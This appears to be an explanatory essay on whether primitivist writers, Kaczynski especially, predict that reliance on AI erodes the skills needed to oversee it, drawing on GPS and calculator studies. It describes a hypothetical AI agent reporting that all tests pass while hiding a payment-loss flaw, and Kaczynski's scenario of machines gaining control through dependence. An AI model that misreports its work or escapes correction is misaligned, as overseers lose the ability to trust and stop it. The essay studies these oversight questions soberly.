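# Does the primitivist critique of technology predict that people will lose the skills needed to oversee advanced AI?

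## What are primitivism, skill atrophy and AI oversight?

Primitivism is the view that civilisation and its technology, not just their misuse, make people dependent and unfree. Primitivists also argue that people who live with complex technology give up skills that people with simpler tools had, and lose their independence as a result. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), this argument suggests that people who let AI systems do their work may lose the abilities they need to check those systems, correct them or switch them off. Medical educators with no interest in primitivism have raised the same concern. Writers use "deskilling" for several different events and "human oversight" for several different jobs, so both terms need defining before the evidence can be assessed.

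### Primitivism

The primitivist movement took shape around the *Fifth Estate*, a Detroit newspaper founded in 1965. Wachsberger, a chronicler of the American underground press, dates the paper's turn to anarchism to 1975. Over the next decade, its writers came to doubt most of the left's assumption that industrial machinery was sound and only its ownership was wrong. The paper's *Renew the Earthly Paradise* (1986) described how this had led them to a critique of "the technological structure of civilization" and a fresh look at indigenous and early societies. It concluded, "In this sense we are primitivists."

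Anarcho-primitivism is the best-known form of primitivism. John Moore's *A Primitivist Primer* describes it as a current that "critiques the totality of civilization from an anarchist perspective". Moore argued that Marxists and anarchists from older traditions want to take over civilisation and remove its worst abuses, whereas anarcho-primitivists object to all of it. He admitted that few of the people he was describing liked the label. He considered Fredy Perlman's *Against His-Story, Against Leviathan!* the movement's most important text, but Perlman himself rejected ideological labels.

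Primitivist writers also disagreed about where things went wrong. Perlman blamed the first impersonal institutions, meaning arrangements of power that no longer depended on relations between particular people. John Zerzan, the movement's other main theorist, traced the problem much further back, to number, language, art and the reckoning of time, followed later by agriculture. In his lecture *Green Anarchy, Primitivism, and the Critique of Technology*, Zerzan (2005) treated domestication, the division of labour and industrial technology as the defining features of civilisation. Neither man offered a plan for what should replace civilisation. Moore insisted that anarcho-primitivists did not want to go "back to the caves" and thought the society they hoped for would be unprecedented.

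They also do not object to everything that people make. Moore took from Perlman a distinction between tools and technology, and much of the later argument depends on it. One of Perlman's examples of a tool is the digging stick. A woman who wants to dig up roots cuts a branch and sharpens one end. If the stick breaks, she makes another, and nobody can withhold it from her. A wall takes more people to build, but they need to cooperate only once. Technology, by contrast, comes out of what Moore called "large-scale interlocking systems of extraction, production, distribution and consumption", and he held that such systems require mass control and obedience.

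An electricity grid fits that description well. Miners dig the copper, factories wind the transformers, and controllers match generation to demand second by second. A householder uses all this by pressing a switch, but cannot build, repair or govern any of it. The distinction depends on how people have to organise themselves. It has little to do with how ingenious the object is, since a good canoe requires far more of its owner than a light switch does.

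Technologies in the middle of the range are harder to classify. A village smith can forge a hoe, but the iron may come from a distant mine. Primitivists who judge technologies by the social organisation they require have to say how much is too much, and Moore reported that primitivists were still debating which technical forms, if any, their society could keep. The Fifth Estate conceded in 1979 that its writers all wanted central heating and flush toilets, and left open whether anyone could have these on acceptable terms.

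### Where Ted Kaczynski belongs

In *Industrial society and its future*, Ted Kaczynski (1995), a former mathematician who lived alone in a cabin in Montana, offered a more practical test. He separated small-scale technology from "organization-dependent technology" such as the refrigerator, which a handful of local craftsmen could hardly build without factory-made parts or a modern machine shop.

Kaczynski murdered three people and injured 23 in bombings between 1978 and 1995. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* names the dead as Hugh Scrutton, a computer shop owner; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, a timber industry lobbyist. Newspapers printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995 after he promised to stop the attacks if they did.

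Journalists and scholars have linked Kaczynski to several movements. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, the political theorist Sean Fleming (2024) checked those labels against the journals, drafts and letters that survive in two university archives. He concluded that Kaczynski was "definitely a primitivist" but "never an anarcho-primitivist". The documents support this conclusion. Kaczynski took most of his critique of technology from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and his picture of human nature from popular science. He seems to have read none of the major anarchists, and he had not heard of Zerzan until after his arrest. He had called himself an anarchist because he felt he needed a label, and later regretted it.

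Zerzan still became one of Kaczynski's closest confidants, but objected that mail bombs were too random and could easily kill children or postal workers. They eventually fell out over aims. Kaczynski wanted to destroy the industrial system and regarded racism and sexism as distractions from that goal. Fleming sees this as a difference of doctrine, because green anarchists consider technology only one form of domination among many.

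Zerzan and Kaczynski also disagreed about the past. Zerzan wrote that life before agriculture was largely one of "leisure, intimacy with nature, sensual wisdom, sexual equality, and health" (quoted in Lagarde, 2022, *What is to blame for our suffering?*). Kaczynski (2008), in *The Truth About Primitive Life*, called this kind of picture a myth with some truth in it. Anarcho-primitivists often cited a working week of about fifteen hours among the Bushmen of the Dobe region in southern Africa. Kaczynski replied that this figure covered only hunting and foraging, and that the week came to more than forty hours once food preparation, firewood gathering and other necessary work were included. He did not have the original fieldwork to hand and relied on another anthropologist's summary, but Bob Black, whose essay on "primitive affluence" was a source for the idea of easy living, had already accepted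 the correction.

Kaczynski still thought that hunter-gatherers had better working lives, because their work took skill, served an obvious purpose and wasn't directed by a boss. His version of primitivism therefore doesn't depend on the claim that they had a lot of leisure, which makes it the stronger version to test on the subject of skill. His crimes have no bearing on whether people lose abilities they stop using.

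### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and losing the trade

Skill atrophy is the decline of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a translator who drafted everything herself for ten years and then spent ten years correcting machine drafts might struggle, when the software is down, with a page she would once have translated quickly. To show atrophy, a researcher needs to compare her unaided performance, meaning how well she translates without the software, with how well she did before, because a poor result today could also mean that she was never skilled.

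Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during the learning years. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) discusses a doctor in the second year of specialist training who had a note written by AI. The note was flawless in structure and detail, but the doctor struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked. The case illustrates never-skilling but does not prove that it happened here, since a tired trainee may fail to explain one note and still reason well about the next patient. Never-skilled people have to be compared with people who learned without the machine, because they never had the skill themselves and so their own past performance cannot reveal the loss.

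Learners are poor judges of their own skill. Tsim and colleagues cite a study by Cleary and others of 157 first-year medical students, in which at least 95 per cent overestimated how well they had taken a history or examined a simulated patient. The study concerned ordinary beginners and did not measure harm from AI, but it is a good reason to prefer tests to questionnaires. Tsim and colleagues also distinguish "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a faulty skill that passes for real learning.

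The disappearance of an occupation is also different from skill atrophy. Electric street lighting put lamplighters out of work, but they still knew how to light gas lamps. There was no longer a reason to teach anyone else, so the skill disappeared from the town as the old lamplighters died. In principle, an occupation can also keep all its members, or even grow, while each of them becomes less able to work without a machine. Employment figures are therefore weak evidence for or against skill atrophy.

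"Deskilling" is a general term for all of this, which causes confusion. Tsim and colleagues use it to mean skill atrophy, the decline of skills through disuse. Sociologists of work more often mean that an employer has broken a craft into simple tasks that need less training. A claim that AI "deskills" radiologists could be about individual radiologists, the next generation or the job itself, and each claim needs different evidence.

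### Oversight

Human oversight of AI has only recently had anything like a standard definition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes one developed from a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. They add that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Their account divides fairly naturally into four activities: understanding what the system does, detecting its errors, correcting them, and stopping the system if necessary.

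Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to speed up the program that records a shop's payments. An hour later the agent returns changes to thirty files and reports that every test passes. To understand the change, she has to work out what the new code does and compare it with what the shop needs. She finds that the program now holds payments in memory and writes them to disk in batches, which is why it runs faster.

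To detect the error, she also has to see that a power cut between two batches would wipe out the record of payments customers have already made. None of the tests simulates a power cut, so passing them doesn't rule out the error. To correct it, she can rewrite that part herself, or tell the agent exactly what to change and then check its second attempt. Stopping means rejecting the change or, if the program is already running, shutting it down, withdrawing the agent's access and going back to the old version.

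The four activities require different things of her. She can stop the agent without understanding its code if she has the authority, a control that works, and a fallback, meaning a way to carry on the task once the AI is off. A shop that cannot take payments without the new program has a weak fallback, even if its engineer is highly skilled. She may also spot the flaw at once but have no power to delay the release. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

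The engineer may also still have the skill but not use it. Suppose the agent's last fifty changes were all fine, so she approves this bad one after a glance. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. From outside it looks the same as skill atrophy, because a bad change goes through in both cases. But an engineer with automation bias alone will still do well when she has to write or examine similar code without the agent. The two may reinforce each other over time, since a reviewer who seldom checks closely gets little practice at checking.

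An engineer could also fail to oversee an AI agent even with her skills intact. The agent might produce a change so large, or so unlike anything a person would write, that no engineer could trace its consequences in the time available, even one who had written code by hand every day of her career. Practice would do little to solve this problem, though it would help an engineer whose skills had declined. Accident reports may not show whether a failure came from lost skill or from a change that no engineer could have traced in time.

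AI oversight seldom depends on a single reviewer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who check outputs as they appear from those who monitor a system's record over weeks and those who enforce the rules. In a hospital, one radiologist might correct an AI-written report while colleagues look for a gradual drift in the system's accuracy. One person's lapse then matters less, unless the others have lost the same skill. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

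An afternoon like the engineer's is ordinary in late 2026. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and the people there increasingly direct the AI and review its code. Many of them learned to judge code by writing it for years, but they now write much less. Their newest colleagues may never write much, although some of the code they approve will be used to build the next generation of AI systems.

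## What does the primitivist argument predict about skill and about AI?

No primitivist text contains a complete argument that runs from heavy use of AI to failed oversight. A reader has to assemble one from writings that span more than two and a half centuries, most of which concern physical skills, factories or early computers. Between them, these writings make four main claims:

- The disuse claim is that people lose skills they no longer practise.
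- The specialisation claim is that division of labour leaves each person unable to provide for themselves and dependent on experts.
- The complexity claim is that decisions become too complex for any human to make well, whether or not anyone has lost a skill.
- The lock-in claim is that people cannot reverse their dependence on a technology, and cannot have its benefits without becoming dependent.

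Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A translator might lose her fluency and regain it after a month of practice, which would fit the disuse claim but not the lock-in claim. A town might depend entirely on a waterworks whose engineers are as skilled as ever.

### Disuse

The disuse claim is much older than primitivism. In his *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1754), the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a "savage man" whose body was the only instrument he knew, and who could therefore do things with it that civilised people cannot. Rousseau doubted that this man could have snapped such thick branches by hand if he had owned an axe, thrown stones so hard if he had owned a sling, climbed so nimbly if he had owned a ladder, or run so fast if he had owned a horse. He granted that a civilised man with time to gather his machines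 would easily beat the savage man, but expected him to lose badly if both fought naked and unarmed.

Rousseau's imagined fight compares unaided performance, but he had no results to report and said early on that he would set the facts aside and reason hypothetically. His examples also fit never-skilling better than skill atrophy, since the civilised man grew up with axes and never learned to snap branches with his hands.

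The examples are a problem for primitivists too. An axe, a sling and a ladder are all tools by Perlman's test, since one person or a small group can make them. If using a sling weakens the throwing arm, then people lose skills whenever they adopt an easier method, whether it relies on a simple tool or a large technological system. The slinger also gains a skill, since using a sling takes practice. So the disuse claim gives no reason to object to large technological systems in particular, and it doesn't show that people end up with less skill overall.

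A passage in "Against the Megamachine", an essay printed in the newspaper *Fifth Estate* in July 1981, comes closer to present worries about AI. The next issue credited the essay to "T. Fulano", a pen name of David Watson. Watson expected computers to reshape language and daily life until some modes of thinking would "become atrophied and disappear". He added, "Later generations will not miss what they never had." A revised version of the essay appears under his own name in *The Origins of Primitivism* (2010), a collection of early primitivist essays. In his introduction to the collection, Watson still favoured a "reasoned primitivism" but complained that much of anarcho-primitivism had become simplistic and dogmatic.

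Watson thought that only what could fit into a computer would survive, so each generation would inherit less than the one before. Although he used the word "atrophied", he was describing never-skilling across a whole culture rather than people losing skills through disuse.

The same essay has an example that bears more directly on oversight. Watson took it from Siegfried Giedion, a historian of architecture and technology who had studied how factories took over the baking of bread. The machinery needed a uniform product, and the loaf became softer and sweeter. Giedion thought that public taste then changed to suit it. If he was right, buyers lost both the ability to bake and the standard by which they would once have judged the loaf bad. An editor who reads mostly AI-written prose might likewise stop noticing its faults. Watson admitted that it was hard to demonstrate how the change in taste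 had come about, and applying the idea to editors would require better evidence.

### Specialisation

*What is Green Anarchy?*, an anonymous primer from the magazine Green Anarchy, states the specialisation claim most plainly. It argues that division of labour makes people "more useful to the system, and less useful to ourselves". On this view, people can no longer go out and find what they and their families need to survive, so they have to buy it, and various kinds of experts gain power over them. Fifth Estate's *Notes on "Soft Tech"* (1983) similarly described the workers of industrial society as "incapable of directly creating the means of their own subsistence".

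Kaczynski wrote that a hunter-gatherer who needed food knew how to find and prepare edible roots, and how to track game and kill it with weapons he had made himself. Industrial society, he argued, has far more power over nature than any band of hunters, but large organisations hold nearly all of that power. Individuals can use a little of it, but they usually need a licence.

In *TechnoMadness* (2019), Zerzan called specialisation the core feature of technology's advance and argued that it always weakens the individual. He wrote that people were becoming "ever more deskilled and dependent" and saw signs of surrender to a technological world. He did not name a skill they had lost or suggest how to measure the loss, so the claim is hard to test.

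The primitivist argument concerns the range of things a person can do, and it implies very little about how well specialists do their own jobs. A radiologist who could not find food in a forest may be excellent at reading scans, and that is the skill that matters when she oversees a medical AI.

Kaczynski even expected the demand for skill to rise if computer scientists failed to develop artificial intelligence. In paragraph 175 of his manifesto, he wrote that machines would still take over the simpler tasks, and that people who could not reach the required level of training would struggle to find work. Those who kept their jobs would need "more and more training, more and more ability", although their work would narrow to "one tiny slice of reality".

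Watson expected something closer to the opposite. His *1984*, written under another pen name, George Bradford (1984), described a computer industry in which unskilled, underpaid workers would do deadening jobs. A study showing that computers had made jobs more skilled would therefore count against Bradford but not Kaczynski, while one showing that they had made jobs less skilled would count only against Kaczynski.

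Dependence on experts is a more serious problem for oversight when the experts also depend on AI. A patient who cannot judge a radiologist's report can ask for a second opinion, but that is less reassuring if both radiologists learned to read scans with the same AI and miss the same things. None of these writers described such a case, though Bradford complained of a "universal deference to machines, experts and information", which resembles automation bias more than lost skill.

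### Complexity

Kaczynski came closest to the subject of AI oversight in paragraph 172, where he supposed that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. In that case, he wrote, either the machines might make all their own decisions without "human oversight," or people might keep control of them.

In paragraph 173, Kaczynski suggests that people might drift into dependence on machines, without choosing to hand over power or having machines seize it. As society's problems grew more complex and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more of their decisions, "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones". Eventually, the decisions needed to keep the system running might become too complex for humans to make intelligently, leaving the machines in effective control. People could not switch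 the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

In Kaczynski's account, people delegate decisions, the decisions become harder, and society comes to depend on the results. Skill atrophy plays no part in this. If an AI system balanced a continent's electricity supply by adjusting millions of batteries, cars and heaters every second, even a grid controller who had practised every day for decades would be unable to take over.

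Studies of skill loss therefore provide no evidence for or against the complexity claim, whether they find that AI causes severe skill atrophy or has no effect on people's unaided performance.

Kaczynski argued that if humans could not make the decisions, machines would be in control, but he did not consider whether humans might still be able to check the machines' decisions. Some decisions, though not all, are much easier to check than to make. Few people could write a timetable for a thousand trains, but anyone can check whether it sends two of them to the same platform at the same time.

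Paragraph 173 describes a danger he took seriously, but it isn't a firm forecast. He wrote that the human race "might easily" drift into this position and that the stage of excessive complexity "may" be reached, and he declined to guess how the machines would then behave.

Paragraph 174 covers the other possibility, that people keep control. Kaczynski thought that ordinary people might still control their own cars and personal computers, while a "tiny elite" controlled the large systems. The elite would still oversee advanced AI, but most people would have no part in it. Any loss of skills by the average person would make little difference as long as the elite kept the skills it needed.

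### Lock-in

Kaczynski illustrated the lock-in claim with the car. When cars first appeared, nobody had to buy one, and a person who preferred to walk lost nothing. Then cities changed to suit the car, until most people no longer lived within walking distance of their jobs and shops and had to drive or use public transport. He concluded that a technology that is optional at first does not necessarily stay optional.

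The example does not depend on anyone losing a skill. Commuters can still walk, but the office is now twenty miles away. His claim that switching off the machines would amount to suicide has a similar basis. He believed the world's population had grown too large to feed itself without advanced technology, so a sudden breakdown would kill many people. Teaching everyone to hunt would not solve that problem, because there would not be enough game.

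Other primitivists made the same claim about computers. Bradford wrote in 1984 that doing without the computer altogether was "increasingly unthinkable". The *Fifth Estate* (1993) argued that capitalism endlessly creates things that immediately become necessities. Zerzan described technology as "irreversible, directional, and cumulative". Green Anarchy's explanation was that each time-saving device requires further technology to fuel, maintain and repair it. Scalable oversight uses methods, often including other AI, that are meant to let people supervise AI more capable than themselves. Someone who took the primitivist view would probably dismiss it as another layer of machinery that people had come to depend on.

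Primitivists also deny that people can adopt a technology in moderation. Kaczynski argued that modern technology is so interconnected that anyone who wants to keep some of it ends up keeping most of it. He compared humanity to an alcoholic who sits down by a barrel of wine and promises himself one small drink. Fifth Estate's *Technological Invasion* (1981), subtitled "The Snowmobile Revolution", warned that even "seemingly innocuous" small technologies undo an indigenous society overnight. Zerzan rejected Gandhi's view that industrial technology was acceptable if it respected values such as simplicity and self-reliance, comparing this to accepting cancer if it respected the body.

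Watson raised a more interesting objection to moderation in reply to the futurist Alvin Toffler, who had proposed testing new technologies on limited groups and studying the side effects before releasing them more widely. Watson answered that new technologies appear everywhere at once and change their surroundings, so a trial of one component cannot reveal what the whole system will do. This is a reasonable point about some effects. A trial at one hospital could show whether its doctors lose skill, but not what happens when every medical school in the country has changed its teaching to suit the machine.

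The loss of individual skills can hardly be what primitivists think people cannot reverse, because they urge people to recover those skills. Watson called on his readers to "recapture our skills", and Green Anarchy wanted people to relearn how to feed, shelter and heal themselves from the plants and animals around them. Kaczynski thought that people without refrigerators could build icehouses or go back to drying their food. He also knew of no significant case in which small-scale technology had been lost. After the fall of Rome, he wrote, village craftsmen could still build water wheels and smiths could still make steel, while the aqueducts, which depended on a large organisation, fell into disrepair.

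Watson wrote that once certain skills disappear "they rarely are revived", which allows that some are. Rousseau also allowed for recovery. He warned that peoples accustomed to masters can no longer do without them, but he described how the Romans, whom he thought unfit to govern themselves after the expulsion of their kings, gradually learned to do it. The lock-in claim is best read as a claim about societies. As long as the technological system lasts, a society that has come to depend on a machine will give it up only for a more advanced one.

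### From heavy use of AI to failed oversight

With these pieces, a modern reader can set out the full argument:

1. People give AI more and more of their work and decisions, because its results are better. Kaczynski supplies this premise.
2. As a result, they stop practising the work themselves, and newcomers never learn it. Rousseau assumed as much about the body. The reader has to extend it to mental work, and to assume that people don't keep practising for some other reason.
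3. Without practice, people become unable to do the work well unaided. This is the disuse claim, together with never-skilling.
4. People who cannot do the work well unaided cannot reliably judge whether an AI has done it well. The reader must add this.
5. No colleague, test or other machine can make up for what they have lost. The reader must add this too, although the specialisation claim gives some reason to worry about relying on experts.
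6. The AI's errors therefore go unnoticed or uncorrected. This follows from the earlier steps, as long as the AI makes errors that matter.
7. Society has come to depend on the AI so heavily that it cannot switch it off. Kaczynski supplies this, and so does Zerzan in more general terms.
8. People can therefore neither correct the AI nor stop it.

The texts best support the beginning and end of this argument, but contain almost nothing on the middle step, where lost skill is supposed to cause failed oversight. The revised version of Watson's essay in *The Origins of Primitivism* comes nearest. He wrote that computers impose a narrow range of choices and leave people with a "diminishing capacity to recognize the difference", but his example was the difference between staring at a screen and gardening or walking in the woods. He was worried about people's sense of what is worth doing, which is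 different from an engineer's ability to spot a fault in a program.

Watson came close to denying that skill gives people any control. He quoted the writer Don Fabun, who had suggested that technology seemed like a runaway engine mainly because people had not bothered to learn how it worked or how to steer it. Watson replied that in a technological society, technology would remain in command. If he was right, training better overseers would achieve little, and people would not lose control mainly because overseers lost their skills.

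Kaczynski's argument for failed oversight has fewer steps and relies on delegation, complexity and dependence. It doesn't need the premises about practice, unaided performance or checking, so citing paragraph 173 as a warning about skill atrophy is a misreading.

The argument also depends on whose skills decline. A bank's customers can forget long division without affecting its auditors. For oversight to fail in the way the argument describes, the loss has to reach the people who do the checking or those who would have replaced them.

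Weaker skill also does not always mean weaker oversight. Suppose a skilled reviewer misses 20 per cent of an AI's errors, but after years of relying on the AI she misses 40 per cent. If a second reviewer also misses 40 per cent, and his misses are independent of hers, together they miss 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), slightly less than she used to miss alone. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still miss 40 per cent. The figures are invented, but the example illustrates why the premise about colleagues matters.

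### Which predictions are distinctive?

The four claims and their added premises lead to eight predictions that researchers could test, at least in principle. Most of these predictions are not unique to primitivists.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| People who have long let AI do a task perform worse at it unaided than they once did | They do as well as before, or decline no faster than similar people who kept practising | Anyone who thinks skills need practice |
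| People who learned while AI did the work perform worse unaided than people who learned without it | The two groups do equally well | Anyone who thinks skills need practice |
| Reviewers who have lost a skill miss more of an AI's errors | They catch as many as reviewers who kept it | Many researchers on automation |
| People can do fewer things for themselves and rely on more specialists | Heavy users of AI become more self-sufficient | Most students of the division of labour |
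| Some decisions become too complex even for people who have kept their skills | Skilled people can still make and check the decisions that matter | Many AI safety researchers |
| People lose skill across the board, and new skills do not make up for it | Gains in some skills match or outweigh the losses in others | Zerzan and the *Fifth Estate* |
| Societies and organisations that depend on AI never go back, except by adopting something more advanced | One of them gives up an AI it relied on and carries on by other means | Primitivists |
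| Nobody can use AI in moderation without becoming dependent on it | People use AI for years under rules that preserve their skills and a working fallback | Primitivists |

The predictions about practice come from writers who do not object to technology as such, including the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on automation and the Marxist writer Harry Braverman on the division of labour. It is also common knowledge that a pianist who stops playing for ten years will play worse. Finding the same decline among people who use AI would be important for hospitals and software companies, but it would be weak evidence about whether civilisation makes people unfree.

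Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little. Suppose someone gives primitivism a 10 per cent chance of being right. They give the other 90 per cent to an ordinary view, on which skills need practice but people can manage the problem. A good study is then 95 per cent likely to find skill atrophy if primitivism is right, and 90 per cent likely to find it if the ordinary view is right. After the study finds it, the probability of primitivism is

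(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105.

Observing skill atrophy therefore raises the probability of primitivism only from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. Now suppose that every hospital that tried to limit its use of AI gave up within a few years. If this result were 90 per cent likely on the primitivist view and 30 per cent likely on the ordinary one, it would raise the probability of primitivism from 10 to 25 per cent. These numbers are also invented. The important quantity is the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is close to one for skill atrophy and much larger for a failure of every attempt at moderation.

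Finding that people had lost no skill after years of heavy AI use would do more damage. The disuse claim would be false in their case, and the argument that lost skill leads to failed oversight would lack its premise. The finding would also count against the ordinary view.

The distinctive predictions are harder to test, partly because primitivists worded them loosely. Kaczynski conceded that laws or customs might hold back a technology for a while, but maintained that they would break down "sooner or later", so ten years of successful restraint would not count against his claim. He did put dates on one prediction. In 1995 he wrote that if the industrial system survived another 40 to 100 years, to between 2035 and 2095, it was overwhelmingly probable that individuals would by then be more dependent than ever on large organisations. That forecast is broad enough to come true without AI playing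 much part.

The prediction that people lose skills of every kind has a similar difficulty. An engineer who writes less code may become better at specifying what a program should do and at finding weaknesses in its design. A primitivist could reply that these skills don't matter because they are useful only inside the technological system. But if critics may dismiss every gain in this way, no evidence could count against the prediction. The fairest measure of a person's ability to oversee an AI is how many of its serious errors they catch and correct, whichever skills they use.

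### Moral complaint and forecast

Much of primitivism is a moral complaint, and some readers will object that it therefore predicts nothing. Kaczynski's claim that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life, for example, is a value judgement that no experiment could disprove. Green Anarchy reported that most anti-civilisation anarchists reject science as a way of understanding the world, so many of them would presumably not accept the results of a test.

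But the moral complaint rests on claims about cause and effect. Kaczynski criticized the car because he thought it had made people dependent, and his example would have failed if cities had stayed walkable. The *Fifth Estate* criticized snowmobiles for what they supposedly did to societies that adopted them. Such claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of freedom. The objection applies more to a phrase like Zerzan's "deskilled and dependent", which becomes a prediction only after somebody else has decided which skills to measure, in whom, and compared with what.

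These writers want to abolish systems of this kind, which raises a different doubt about consulting them on how to supervise one. Kaczynski insisted that destroying the industrial system must be the revolutionaries' only goal, and Green Anarchy disclaimed any wish to "run society" in any form. Still, a person who wants a chemical plant shut down may be right that its valves are corroding, and the plant's engineers should check the valves even if they reject the case for closing it.

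People who want to abolish a technology have little reason to look for ways to live with it safely. So if primitivist texts mention no training scheme or fallback that would keep overseers competent, the omission is not evidence that such measures would fail.

Because of their aims, good oversight could also count against only part of their case. In paragraph 174, Kaczynski imagined a future in which humans kept control of the machines and a well-meaning elite looked after everyone's physical needs. He still thought that people would be reduced to "the status of domestic animals". Evidence that people can supervise advanced AI would therefore count against the argument that lost skill leads to failed oversight, but it would have given him no reason to change his mind about technology.

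## Did earlier technologies take skills away from the people who used them?

Inuit hunters in Igloolik, a hamlet on a small, low island in the Canadian Arctic, have usually travelled without maps or compasses, even though sea ice surrounds the island for much of the year and the nearby land has few landmarks. Aporta (2003), in *Old Routes, New Trails*, studied how they find their way and what changed when they began to use GPS. He wrote the chapter on GPS with Eric Higgs, and they published it in 2005 as "Satellite Culture".

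The hunters' adoption of GPS comes close to what primitivists describe. Each hunter knew how to navigate, and nobody could withhold that skill from him, but a GPS receiver is useless without satellites, ground stations and the cooperation of a distant government.

The hunters navigate mainly by the snow. The prevailing wind, Uangnaq, blows from the west-northwest and shapes drifts that hunters can use to tell direction even after the wind has shifted. They also read tides, currents, the behaviour of animals and the line of the horizon. Boys learned these skills while travelling with older relatives, who would ask them during a tea break where a particular place was.

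When Aporta began his research in 1998, about forty hunters owned GPS receivers, and perhaps twenty to thirty were using them or learning to. Within a few years, most people in the hamlet could get one through a relative. Elders who had grown up on the land generally didn't use them. Experienced hunters used GPS as a supplement, especially in fog, when every other clue disappears, and on walrus hunts, when a straight run home saves fuel. Younger hunters who knew less of the old methods relied on it more. One seventeen-year-old spent an afternoon looking for a broken snowmobile with only his father's directions, which used place names and winds, and couldn't find it. The next day he took a map that Aporta had printed from GPS data and went straight to the snowmobile.

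An elder named Louis Alianakuluk described correcting a GPS route during a search for an overdue traveller in a blizzard. The man with the GPS was leading the party in a straight line, which Alianakuluk knew would take them into rough pressure ridges and perhaps to the edge of the ice. He took the lead, steered by the snow and brought them to the same destination by a safer route. The GPS had the right destination but no information about the ice, so only someone who knew the ice could tell that the route was bad.

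These stories are weaker evidence for the disuse claim than they seem. Most of the younger hunters had never learned the skill, which makes this a case of never-skilling. Many of the residents who knew most about wayfinding were in their seventies or eighties, according to Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*. GPS also arrived after families had moved into permanent settlements, children had started going to school, adults had taken paid jobs, and snowmobiles had replaced the slow, quiet dog teams that had given people time to teach. Theo Ikummaq, an experienced hunter, described the teaching as stopping before GPS took its place, saying that some people of his own age relied on GPS "because their fathers didn't sit down with them".

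Aporta and Higgs likewise saw GPS as a solution to problems that earlier changes had created. Hunters with weekday jobs, for example, had to hunt at weekends whatever the weather and could not wait three days for fog to lift. This resembles Kaczynski's example of the car more than Rousseau's example of the axe. Aporta and Higgs declined to judge how important the lost knowledge was, and they rejected the idea that a machine has the same effects wherever people adopt it. The local research centre used GPS courses to revive interest in the older methods. Aporta and Higgs saw signs that this had worked, although nobody had formally evaluated it.

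### What GPS does to spatial memory

Aporta did not test anyone's skill before and after they adopted GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, came closer. They recruited 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, estimated how many hours each had used GPS, and asked them to solve two virtual mazes without it.

One maze had twelve paths in a landscape of mountains, trees and pyramids. The drivers saw two neighbouring paths at a time and learned which held an object. Then the researchers changed the pairs. Drivers who had learned where an object lay relative to the landmarks could still find it, but those who had learned a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids" tended to go wrong.

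Drivers with more GPS experience did somewhat worse when they first met the new pairs and drew poorer maps of the second maze. Each correlation was −0.22, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the differences between drivers. Six of the eleven measures showed no clear relationship with lifetime GPS use.

Of the thirteen drivers who came back about three years later, those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined more on several measures, including map drawing. Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that GPS had caused the decline, and that people with a poor sense of direction had not simply turned to GPS, because heavy users rated their sense of direction no lower than light users did. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. In the first maze, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse once the pairs had changed, and in the second they did no better than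 the others. The ratings therefore don't rule out that weaker navigators use GPS more.

Larger studies have given mixed results. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) pooled 18 studies and found that people who used GPS more knew slightly less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18). It found no clear effect on wayfinding, but eight of the nine wayfinding experiments it reviewed tested people while the GPS was on, so they reveal little about unaided performance. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 822 people with a mobile game that predicts real-world wayfinding, and found no significant link between their scores and reliance on GPS. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025), healthy older adults who depended more on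 GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on navigation tests.

GPS probably leads people to learn less about the places they travel through, because they have less need to pay attention. The evidence that years of use weaken a general ability to navigate is limited, and it comes from ordinary drivers who never had a skill like Alianakuluk's.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators became better at calculation and problem-solving. In the earlier review, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986), pupils used calculators alongside ordinary teaching, so they went on practising. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is evidence against a general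 mental decline, though healthier people may also find technology easier to use.

### What a group knows

In a 2004 paper on Tasmania, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked what skills a whole population can maintain, whereas primitivists usually ask what one person can do alone. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago. On Henrich's reading of the archaeology, Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools, fitted winter clothing and most fishing gear, even though no machine had taken over these tasks.

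Henrich explained the losses with a model of learning. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary, and β measures how much, so a few learners outdo the person they copied. Larger groups produce more of these lucky or gifted learners. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

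−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

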